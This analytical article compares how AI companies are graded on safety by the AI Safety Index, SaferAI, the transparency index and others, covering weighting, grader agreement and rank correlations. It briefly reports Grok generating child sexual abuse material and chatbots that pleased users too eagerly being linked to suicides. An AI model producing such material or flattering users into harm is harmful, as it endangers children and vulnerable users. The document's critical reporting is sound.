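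Without the Current Harms domain, xAI could have come fifth instead of seventh. Its six domain scores add up to 3.90, and its F in Current Harms represents a score between 0 and 0.7, so the other five average between 0.64 and 0.78. The same calculation gives Z.ai between 0.66 and 0.72, and Alibaba Cloud between 0.64 and 0.70. In Current Harms, reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its model, Grok, had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

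Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hold the top four places, in that order, whichever domain is left out. The order lower down is less certain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are effectively tied, 0.01 apart. DeepSeek could pass xAI if Safety Frameworks were left out, and Mistral could pass DeepSeek if Current Harms were left out, but each would need its unpublished domain scores to be at the favourable end of the possible range.

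Ranks in the lower half were already doubtful in December 2025, when the scores of xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek were all within 0.15 of one another. Meta has since climbed from sixth to fourth by gaining only 0.22. The leaders are much further ahead of the rest, with Google DeepMind 0.69 above Meta, the widest gap between neighbours in the table. These calculations all use the same reviewers' grades, so they can't show whether another panel would agree.

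### Objections to the scheme

Reviewers rely mainly on public material, so they can mistake a company's lack of disclosure for carelessness. The institute says it chose indicators with this in mind. For example, it doesn't grade spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks. It concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to document.

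This makes low grades harder to interpret than high ones. The scale for Risk Assessment defines an F as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral got Fs after publishing little or nothing that reviewers could assess. That supports "no credible assessment" but doesn't show whether serious harm is uncontrolled. In the governance domain, reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

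Disclosure also varies by country. American companies often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies rely more on laws, official standards and drafts of future rules. The institute therefore gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain, sorted by how binding they are. For the 2026 edition, it also listed relevant provisions of European rules and American state rules, as background rather than a grading rubric.

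The summaries of Chinese law help where a rule matches an indicator. A national standard requires companies to label AI-generated content, so the sheet credits all three Chinese companies with text watermarking, which only Google does among the other six. But China has no binding national rule on the severe risks covered by Risk Assessment, so the summary gave reviewers little to credit. The institute also cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval. A low grade for openness may partly reflect such instructions, and the summaries don't correct for that.

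Mistral told the news agency AFP that the scheme doesn't suit the way it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" but got no reply to its survey. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't address whether the scheme suits Mistral's approach.

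The point is partly right. One indicator grades companies on whether they stop people from removing a model's safeguards, which is very hard once people have their own copy of the model. Another favours open models, because it gives credit for letting customers run a model privately. But most of Mistral's low grades have little to do with openness. An open developer can still protect whistleblowers and publish a safety framework, and Mistral had promised to publish one. Its model also scored 0.67 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark, the lowest of the eight models with a result. Z.ai, which also releases the weights of its best model, scored 0.81 and finished well ahead of Mistral in the index overall.

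Meta's case also suggests that keeping a model closed does not easily improve a company's grade. In December 2025 the institute advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights, and Meta kept the weights of its newest flagship model private. Yet its grade for Current Harms, the domain that includes the indicator on removing safeguards, fell from a D+ to a D-. Meta rose in the ranking because its grades improved in four other domains.

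Two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing concern the institute's own projects. One records whether a company answered the index's survey, and the other whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The institute argues that signing commits a company publicly to restraint, but someone can take the risks seriously and still think a ban is a mistake.

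If a reviewer gave all ten indicators equal weight, each could move a company's overall score by at most 0.07. That is more than OpenAI needed to keep its C+, but far too little to change any of the top four places. Reviewers don't seem to have given the statement much weight, since Z.ai got a D in the domain even though its chief executive was the only company leader to sign it.

A broader problem is that the grading scale for Information Sharing combines a company's politics with its openness. To earn an A, a company must advocate stronger safety and accountability rules, and discouraging stronger oversight is one criterion for a D. A company that discloses a great deal could lose marks for opposing a particular bill, even if its objections are sound.

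The panel is also open to challenge, because some reviewers hold views that may well lead them to grade more harshly than other experts would. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, started a well-known public statement on AI risk. Sneha Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has said companies should show that the annual risk of losing control of AI is below one in a hundred million. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it recruited mainly from universities for the first edition. When that edition came out, Tegmark defended the reviewers by citing their "decades of combined experience", according to the Future of Life Institute. Academics without a financial motive still have prior beliefs, and the institute accepts that reviewers' backgrounds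 shape their judgements.

The reviewers' concerns vary, though. One complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and are out of touch with risks that are already killing people. Another objected to relying on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended, as the main safety strategy. This reviewer argued that some of the worst harms so far, such as suicides linked to chatbots, came from systems that were too eager to please their users.

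The reviewers' beliefs about extreme risk probably affect grades most in the Existential Safety domain. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover this subject, and says it included the domain because prominent researchers consider planning for such risks urgent. The domain also attracts much of the attention the index receives. Kulp's (2025) article on the December 2025 edition, *It's 'kind of jarring'*, led with the low grades for existential safety.

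Leaving this domain out of the 2026 results would raise Anthropic to between 2.85 and 2.93, a B-, and OpenAI to about 2.4, a C+. Google DeepMind would still have a C and Meta a D+, and the order of the four would not change. The same beliefs could also have lowered grades in the other five domains, but measuring that effect would require a panel with different views to grade the same evidence.

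## How are companies scored on their published documents?

The reviewers of the AI Safety Index decide for themselves which evidence matters most. Other raters set their criteria in advance and check a company's published documents against each one.

Three of these schemes cover the leading AI companies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored safety frameworks for SaferAI, and its results were later revised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept their promises to the American government. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their flagship models.

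| | Stelling and colleagues (revised) | Wang and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Safety frameworks | Company publications that bear on the promises | Disclosures about the flagship model |
| Companies | 12 | 16 | 13 |
| Criteria | 65, with different weights | 30 | 100 |
| Score on each criterion | 0 to 100% | One point or none | One point or none |
| Highest total | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83% | IBM, 95% |
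| Lowest total | Cohere, 8% | Apple, 13% | xAI and Midjourney, 14% |
| Typical total | 18% (median) | 53% (average) | 41% (average) |

### What SaferAI looks for

Stelling and colleagues derived their criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** how the company looks for ways its models could cause a catastrophe, including ways nobody has thought of yet.
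- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company accepts, and which measurements would show that a model has reached the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards the company will apply, and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can object, and who audits the result.

They expected low scores, because those older industries took decades to develop the practices that the criteria describe.

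In 2024, SaferAI read everything a company had published. It now reads only the company's framework, partly because large companies publish more than small ones, and partly because a research paper may describe something a company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described how it had searched a model for unforeseen problems, but outsiders can't tell from that paper whether Anthropic still does this. The change makes the comparison fairer, but a company now gets no credit for good work it describes elsewhere.

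Graders give each criterion one of seven scores. A criterion that the framework never mentions gets 0%, a decent account with important gaps gets 50%, and the highest possible standard gets 100%. Firm commitments score higher than loose ones. In a draft framework published in February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers try to break its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, xAI said only that it "may" give such testers unredacted copies of its publications, and its scores for outside checks fell.

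Companies can meet a few of the criteria in either of two ways, and the graders count the one that scores higher. For instance, a company that had outsiders thoroughly verify its security could score well without describing its security measures in detail.

### How a statement about risk becomes a score

One group of criteria concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. A complete tolerance includes both the severity of a harm and the highest probability of it that the company will accept. For example, the owner of a dam might accept at most a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a collapse that kills more than ten people.

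OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It doesn't specify what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept. SaferAI scored the framework as follows.

| What the graders look for | Share of the risk tolerance score | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A tolerance for every risk, at least in words | 26.7% | 50% |
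| Probabilities attached to it | 26.7% | 10% |
| Severity multiplied by probability, both in numbers | 26.7% | 0% |
| Consultation of the public or regulators | 10% | 0% |
| Reasons for departing from other industries' norms | 10% | 0% |
| Risk tolerance as a whole | 100% | 16% |

Risk tolerance makes up 35% of the dimension on risk analysis and evaluation, and OpenAI scored 16% on it. The other 65% covers how a company turns its tolerance into measurable limits, and OpenAI scored 34% on that. Its score for the dimension is therefore 28% (0.35 × 16 + 0.65 × 34), which contributes 7 points to its total of 33%.

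Only Meta did better than OpenAI on risk tolerance. Meta got 75% in the first row for naming the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it set a threshold for malicious use, of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind got 10% because it wrote of a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms. All twelve companies got 0% in the third row.

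Risk tolerance counts for less than 9% of the total score, so a company that never says how much risk it accepts could in theory still score 91%. Yet Stelling and colleagues treat the tolerance as one of the foundations of risk management, because without it nobody can tell whether the safeguards are strong enough. If OpenAI had published a full numerical tolerance and changed nothing else, its total would have risen by less than six points. A much heavier weight could encourage companies to make up numbers, though, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed for this part of risk management may not exist yet.

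New laws have since given companies definitions of severe harm to use. The Future of Life Institute quotes Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, updated in March 2026, in which large-scale harm includes more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in financial damage. California's SB 53 uses almost the same figures. Such a definition might earn a better mark in the first row, but it still leaves out what chance of that harm the company would accept.

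### What the twelve companies scored

| Company | Total | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
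| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Best of all companies combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The last row shows the total for an imaginary company that matched the best existing score on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues call this the peer ceiling. In the first edition it was 52% and Anthropic's total was 35%, so the revision made little difference.

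The ceiling shows how much companies could improve by copying one another. It is highest for governance, where the median company scores only 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so Stelling and colleagues suspect that AI companies could have them too but have mostly chosen not to write them into their frameworks. For risk analysis and evaluation, the best practices combined would earn only 39%, which suggests that companies lack good methods to copy.

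The ceiling may still be too optimistic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score comes from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders in model capabilities. Smaller developers may have found better practices, but they may also find ambitious promises easier to write because they face less pressure to carry them out.

None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on having a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. All twelve scored 0% on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

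Some of the differences in scores reflect how much a company wrote. Amazon got 74% for its security measures after describing them over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses. xAI wrote that it had implemented "appropriate information security standards" and got 0%. A reader can't tell from those scores which company's model weights would be harder to steal.

SaferAI also left Mistral, Zhipu AI and four other companies out of the ranking, instead of giving them zeros, because they had not published the frameworks they had promised. As a result, Cohere ranks last for its thin framework, although these six companies published none.

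### SaferAI and the G42 framework

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and then ranked it third of twelve. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in footnotes.

G42's rank depends on its governance score. If SaferAI had averaged only the other three dimensions, G42 would have come fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. In governance, G42 got 90% for a management risk committee, on which no other company scored above 25%. It also got 90% each for promising annual outside audits and for letting employees report concerns anonymously. SaferAI publishes the passages behind its scores, so anyone can check that these provisions are in the text.

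The graders may therefore have treated G42 the same as the other companies, but SaferAI would still have a conflict of interest. A framework that SaferAI's staff helped to write is likely to reflect their own ideas of what a good framework contains, so G42's score partly measures how well it took their advice. That advice may be good, but the other eleven companies did not have the same help before they were graded. An outside grader for G42 would have removed the suspicion of favouritism but not this advantage. Leaving G42 out of the ranking would have removed both, and the median would still have been 18%.

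### Scores for frameworks that companies have replaced

The published totals describe the frameworks available in October 2025. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. By then, three of the five highest-scoring companies had changed their frameworks. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and had reached version 3.4 by July. Google DeepMind and Meta published new versions of theirs in April.

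Anthropic's new policy dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. SaferAI had given the old policy 50% for its commitment to pause, a criterion worth 3.25% of the total. If the new policy got 0% on that criterion and the same scores on everything else, Anthropic would lose 1.6 points, enough to put OpenAI narrowly ahead.

Other changes could raise Anthropic's score. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on regular risk reports and on how outsiders will review them. Anthropic also explained publicly why it made the February change. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, whose frameworks became vaguer without a clear explanation.

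### Scoring promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary promises to the White House, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and marking AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. There were no penalties for breaking the promises and no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

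Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording directly from the text. For example, the promise about research on risks to society became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

Wang and colleagues accept that a yes-or-no score loses information on a topic as broad as privacy, but argue that narrow questions leave less room for opinion. They wrote more specific criteria when their scorers disagreed.

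The assessors made 480 judgements, one for each company on each indicator, using evidence available by 31 December 2024. They searched by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search service, and checked each document it found. They counted only information that the companies had deliberately published, and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This gives each company control over its own score, which the assessors consider fairer. But a company's score would not fall if journalists showed that it had broken a promise.

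OpenAI's 83% corresponds to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple's 13% to four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Seven indicators concern what a company reports publicly about its models, and three concern the security of its model weights. Every indicator is worth the same number of points, so public reporting counts for more than twice as much as weight security.

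Security of model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%, or 8 of the 48 points available. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned those 8 points between them, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

A zero here means the search didn't find sufficient evidence. Some of the 11 companies largely don't develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. Others may have good reasons to keep their defences secret. The companies had also never promised to publish such details, since only one of the eight promises was about public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is fair to judge public promises on public evidence and that most companies could disclose more without harming their interests.

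Part of the problem is how the White House wrote the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future promises specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, apply only to companies for which they make sense, and require a report after, say, six months. Such a report could also show whether a promise changed anything, since a company could score 100% for things it would have done anyway.

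### The transparency index and its reply stage

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of subjects, from the data and computing power used to build a model to the model's effects on the economy. Wan and colleagues, from several American universities, give a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough.

The team contacted 23 companies, asked them to submit reports on their practices, and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports, and the team itself gathered information on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. It then discussed its findings with the companies, which could explain their practices and disclose more before the scores became final. In the first edition, in 2023, companies could only dispute their scores.

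Even a careful search using Wang and colleagues' method can miss documents that a company did publish, because companies often bury them deep in their websites or take them down. A reply stage lets company staff point the raters to the right page. Replies may also make new information public. In 2024, each company that had also taken part the year before published something new.

But the score then depends partly on how much effort a company puts into its replies. Wan and colleagues report that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team. Some of that gap may exist because open companies are more willing to cooperate, and some only because a company assigned someone to answer the questions.

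IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell to other businesses, averaged 78. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. The overall average was 58 in 2024, but the team has since changed many of the indicators.

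A company can score well on this index without being especially safe, since it earns points by telling the public what it does. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but Wang and colleagues had earlier found no evidence that it kept its promise on the security of model weights. The two results cover different subjects and dates, so they don't contradict each other.

Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both schemes, and Wang and colleagues modelled their method on the index's first edition, so any fault in the shared approach could affect both sets of scores. In October 2025 Klyman joined Google, one of the companies in the index. Wan and colleagues say they had finalised the scores by then, that Klyman did no further work on the project, and that Bommasani reviewed Klyman's contributions.

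### A percentage depends on the criteria

AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also gives companies percentages, but its scores cover their work to prevent catastrophic risks generally, including safety research, and not only their frameworks. It gave Meta 5%, while SaferAI gave Meta's framework 21%. The Future of Life Institute gives its reviewers the site's list of safety research as evidence, and says Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025.

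The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, scored AI companies' policies when Anthropic was the only one to have published a scaling policy. It used the British government's list of best practices for the new industry, and gave Anthropic 82% and Google DeepMind 75%. SaferAI later used the standards of nuclear power and aviation, and gave the same two companies 34% and 20%. Both the companies' policies and the scoring standards changed in between, so the lower scores do not show that either company got worse.

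The Leverhulme Centre's comments also show how a company can lose points by misreading a question. Anthropic lost most of its marks on how it controls and audits the data that goes into its models. It seems to have thought the government meant only user data, so it wrote little about its training data. The centre therefore had no answer to grade on training data, though Anthropic may have had relevant practices.

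### Promises and practice

Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), an article about an earlier release of SaferAI's ratings, said that a score of 100% meant a company had implemented safety measures in an exemplary way. SaferAI's scale encourages this reading by defining 90% as a case where implementation "appears complete, robust, and mature". However, the graders read only the company's framework and do not see whether anyone has implemented it.

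xAI provides the clearest example of the difference. It had committed in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, and then released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports them. Its February draft had also set specific limits for dangerous abilities. Grok 4 exceeded the limits for cyberattacks, and the final framework, published a month after the model, no longer contained them. Stelling and colleagues knew all this, but their method scores what a framework promises. They gave xAI 75% for reporting its risks to the public, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, though only 25% for its commitment to share test results.

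A careful company that publishes little can also score too low. Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices companies ought to document, so a low score at least means the framework describes inadequate risk management. That is a reasonable standard for judging a framework, but it is less helpful for deciding which of two companies is safer, since one may simply be better at writing policies.

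A company can earn a good score for a promise that would achieve little even if kept, such as setting a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model or hiring auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. Stelling and colleagues say they would need internal documents and evidence of how well the safeguards work to detect such weaknesses.

Other evidence suggests that companies' conduct often differs from their documents. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what companies do. The institute also marked Meta down in its index for a non-disparagement agreement, which a grader who read only the company's whistleblowing policy would have missed.

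California's fines for breaking a published framework could make companies' promises more reliable, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. A company can't easily break a commitment that says it "may" do something, so cautious lawyers could weaken the wording and lower its SaferAI score without any change in how it handles risk. Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that might review its decisions. The third, in September 2025, referred only to an "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI reduced the company's score. Outsiders can't tell from the new wording whether the councils lost their role or the company just stopped naming them.

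## Do different graders and different ratings agree?

SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score when the company stopped naming its three councils. Another careful grader might have left the score alone, since the councils may well still meet. If graders often differ like this, a company's score depends partly on who graded it. A rater can measure how much graders differ by having two people score the same evidence separately. Comparing one scheme with another is harder, because they may disagree only in what they measure.

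### How often two scorers agree

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, two team members separately decided whether each of 13 companies had earned the point on each of 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues report that the two scorers agreed on 89.4% of these 1,300 decisions.

Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Suppose two scorers read nothing and hand out points at random on 40% of the items. Both would award the point on 16% of items (0.4 × 0.4) and both would refuse it on 36% (0.6 × 0.6), so they would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

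κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the scorers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. Companies' final scores averaged about 40 out of 100 in 2025. If the scorers awarded 40% of the points, chance agreement is 52% and kappa is (0.894 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.78. The real figure was probably a little lower. Companies gained 9.71 points on average after replying to their first scores, so the scorers had probably awarded only about 31% of the points, which puts chance agreement at 57% and kappa at 0.75.

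| Edition | Decisions | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | 0.75 to 0.78 |

The 2023 kappa comes from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), and the other two are estimates from the average scores. The team called 0.67 "substantial" agreement, the usual label for values between 0.61 and 0.80, but those cut-offs are only a convention.

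The correction for chance agreement matters most when companies disclose very little. If companies met only 5% of the indicators, two scorers who each marked 5% as met at random would agree 90.5% of the time. Mistral and Midjourney earned no points on the 34 indicators about the data, computing power and other resources behind their models. Scorers can easily agree that a company has published nothing, so a high agreement rate is stronger evidence of reliable scoring when companies publish a lot.

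On average, the scorers disagreed on between 10 and 11 indicators per company, and the team settled these disagreements by discussion. If a coin toss had settled each one instead, a company's total would usually have landed within about three points of its expected value. A difference of that size would still leave IBM's 95 high and xAI's 14 low, but it makes a gap of a point or two between companies meaningless. The uncertainty would be larger if one scorer were consistently stricter, because the two scorers' totals for a company could then differ by more than ten points.

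Two scorers can also agree and both be wrong. In 2023, most disagreements arose because one scorer had overlooked relevant information or because the two interpreted an indicator's definition differently. If both had overlooked the same document, their scores would have matched. Wan and colleagues found evidence of such omissions when they used an AI agent to search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 indicators per company, while the team had found information that the agent missed on eight. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so people still had to check its findings.

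The companies' replies suggest the same thing, although some of the 9.71 points came from companies disclosing more, not from corrected mistakes. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The scorers were also on the team that wrote the indicators, so outsiders working only from the written definitions would probably agree less often.

### Schemes without a published agreement rate

At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four dimensions and another scored risk governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This process probably catches careless mistakes, but it doesn't measure how often two graders would reach the same score independently. A reviewer who sees a score of 50% with a sensible reason may accept it, even if they would have given 25% without seeing it.

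Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable graders could disagree and that the line between 25% and 50% isn't always clear. Moving from one to the other on a criterion of average weight changes a company's total by about 0.4 points. Since SaferAI publishes its evidence, outsiders could regrade the frameworks without seeing the scores and calculate the agreement rate.

Older scores show how much the results can change. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a July 2025 sheet on the AI Safety Index's website, uses SaferAI's numbering and gives Meta 33% for risk identification and xAI 5%. SaferAI's revised results give Meta 23% and xAI 22%. xAI replaced its draft framework between the two sets of scores, which could explain its rise. Meta's drop may reflect a change in the graders' judgement, since SaferAI rechecked companies against one another whenever one of them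 changed its framework. A ten-point change in one dimension changes the total by 2.5 points.

The AI Safety Index has several graders per domain but publishes only their average. A C could come from six reviewers who all chose a C, or from three who chose an A and three who chose an F. In the second case, the result depends almost entirely on who is on the panel. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank about powerful companies, but the Future of Life Institute could preserve it and still publish the number of graders and the spread of grades in each domain, much as Alaga and colleagues recommend for expert surveys.

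### Do the rankings match?

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's website, gives them 5% and 20% in the version that Stelling and colleagues cite. The two graders rank the companies in opposite order, but their percentages aren't on a common scale. When Stein-Perlman announced the site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), a reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman was also uneasy about the numbers, and wrote on AI Lab Watch (2025) that the scores and weights are "largely judgment calls".

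Comparing the order of the companies avoids the problem of units. SaferAI and the AI Safety Index both cover five companies.

| Company | SaferAI | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

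Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, summarises how well two rankings match. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite orders, and averages 0 for unrelated ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies and d is the difference between a company's two ranks. Meta's rank differs by two places between SaferAI and the December 2025 index, and Google DeepMind's and xAI's ranks differ by one each. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36 ÷ 120, or 0.7. Between SaferAI and the July 2026 index, only Meta's and Google DeepMind's ranks differ, by one place each, so ρ is 0.9. AI Lab Watch's ranking has a correlation of 0.7 with SaferAI's and 0.9 with the July 2026 index's.

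Five companies are too few for these correlations to prove much, even though they look high. Of the 120 possible ways to order five companies, 14 would match SaferAI's ranking at least as well as the December index does, so a random ranking would do so about one time in nine. Only 5 would match it at least as well as the July index does, or one in 24. One close call can also change the coefficient a lot. In December, xAI beat Meta by 0.07 grade points in the Future of Life Institute's index. If Meta had been ahead, the correlation with SaferAI would already have been 0.9.

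The schemes are also not independent. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and it used SaferAI's evidence to prepare its 2026 grading sheets. Its *Risk Governance* sheet (July 2025) covers individual criteria and includes SaferAI's weights. If SaferAI overlooked something in a framework, the institute's reviewers might never see it, and the two schemes would then agree because they shared the same omission.

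This borrowing doesn't explain all of the agreement, because these five companies would have ranked in the same order in July 2026 without the Safety Frameworks domain. But all three schemes also depend heavily on what the same companies choose to publish, so a misleading document could affect all three ratings.

### Why company ratings disagree

Researchers have studied disagreement between ratings much more thoroughly in finance. Investors use environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings to judge how a company treats the environment, its workers and its shareholders. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that sell these ratings. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, according to *ESG In Corporate Filings* (2022), which also mentions an earlier comparison that found 0.31 to 0.53.

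*ESG In Corporate Filings* wrongly interprets a correlation of 0.38 to mean that a second agency gives a similar rating only 38% of the time. A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one agency always gave ten points more than another, their correlation would be perfect even though they never gave the same score. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, which is 50% for the best-matched pair of agencies and 14% for the worst.

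Agencies disagree even about famous companies, so lack of information is unlikely to be the main cause of their disagreement. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) compared four agencies' ratings of the 30 large American companies in the Dow Jones index, and the highest correlation between any two agencies was 0.504. It also describes research that found agencies disagree more when companies disclose more, especially about outcomes such as emissions. Agencies disagree less about policies, such as climate pledges.

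Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted every agency's indicators into one common list of categories, and then separated the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope:** agencies include different categories. One might count political lobbying while another ignores it.
- **Measurement:** agencies assess the same category differently. One might judge the treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits.
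- **Weight:** agencies attach different importance to a category when they calculate the total.

Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon report that measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement between agencies, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. So two agencies that adopted the same weights would still disagree nearly as much. The researchers call this "a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data", according to the law firm Cadwalader.

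The paper also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences its scores in particular categories. An analyst who admires a company may give it the benefit of the doubt on a vague policy. This could affect AI ratings too. Anthropic leads five of the six domains of the 2026 AI Safety Index, either because it does better in all five or because reviewers who think well of it score it more generously throughout. Using entirely separate graders for each domain would make the second explanation less likely. The institute matches reviewers to domains by expertise, but outsiders can't see how much the groups overlap.

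A scheme's ratings can also differ from its own earlier ones because its method has changed. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) cites evidence that an ESG agency's updates and changes of weights can alter scores it has already published. Only 9 of the 100 indicators in the Foundation Model Transparency Index stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, and 55 were completely new. Meta's score fell by 29 points between the two editions. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed, but a drop that large can't be attributed to a change in Meta's openness alone.

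### What separates Meta from Google DeepMind

The same three-part split helps explain the reversal between SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, but only informally, because there are so few companies.

Google DeepMind beats Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead there. SaferAI puts Meta ahead overall, but only by about 0.75 points. Meta leads in three dimensions, and Google DeepMind leads in risk treatment by 27% to 20%. The two would tie if risk treatment counted for about 32% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest split evenly among the other three. Two one-step changes on criteria of average weight would also close the gap.

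Scope seems to matter more. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference partly to safety research, which other schemes count and SaferAI leaves out. But if AI Lab Watch dropped its research category, Google DeepMind would have about 15% and Meta, which gets most of its few points from research, about 1%. The largest part of the gap comes from risk assessment, which is mainly about whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind has 29% in that category and Meta has 1%.

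The schemes differ in scope if "promises to test" and "tests carried out" are separate categories, but in measurement if both belong under "testing". The choice of categories also affects the ESG percentages, since narrower categories turn some disagreements about measurement into disagreements about scope.

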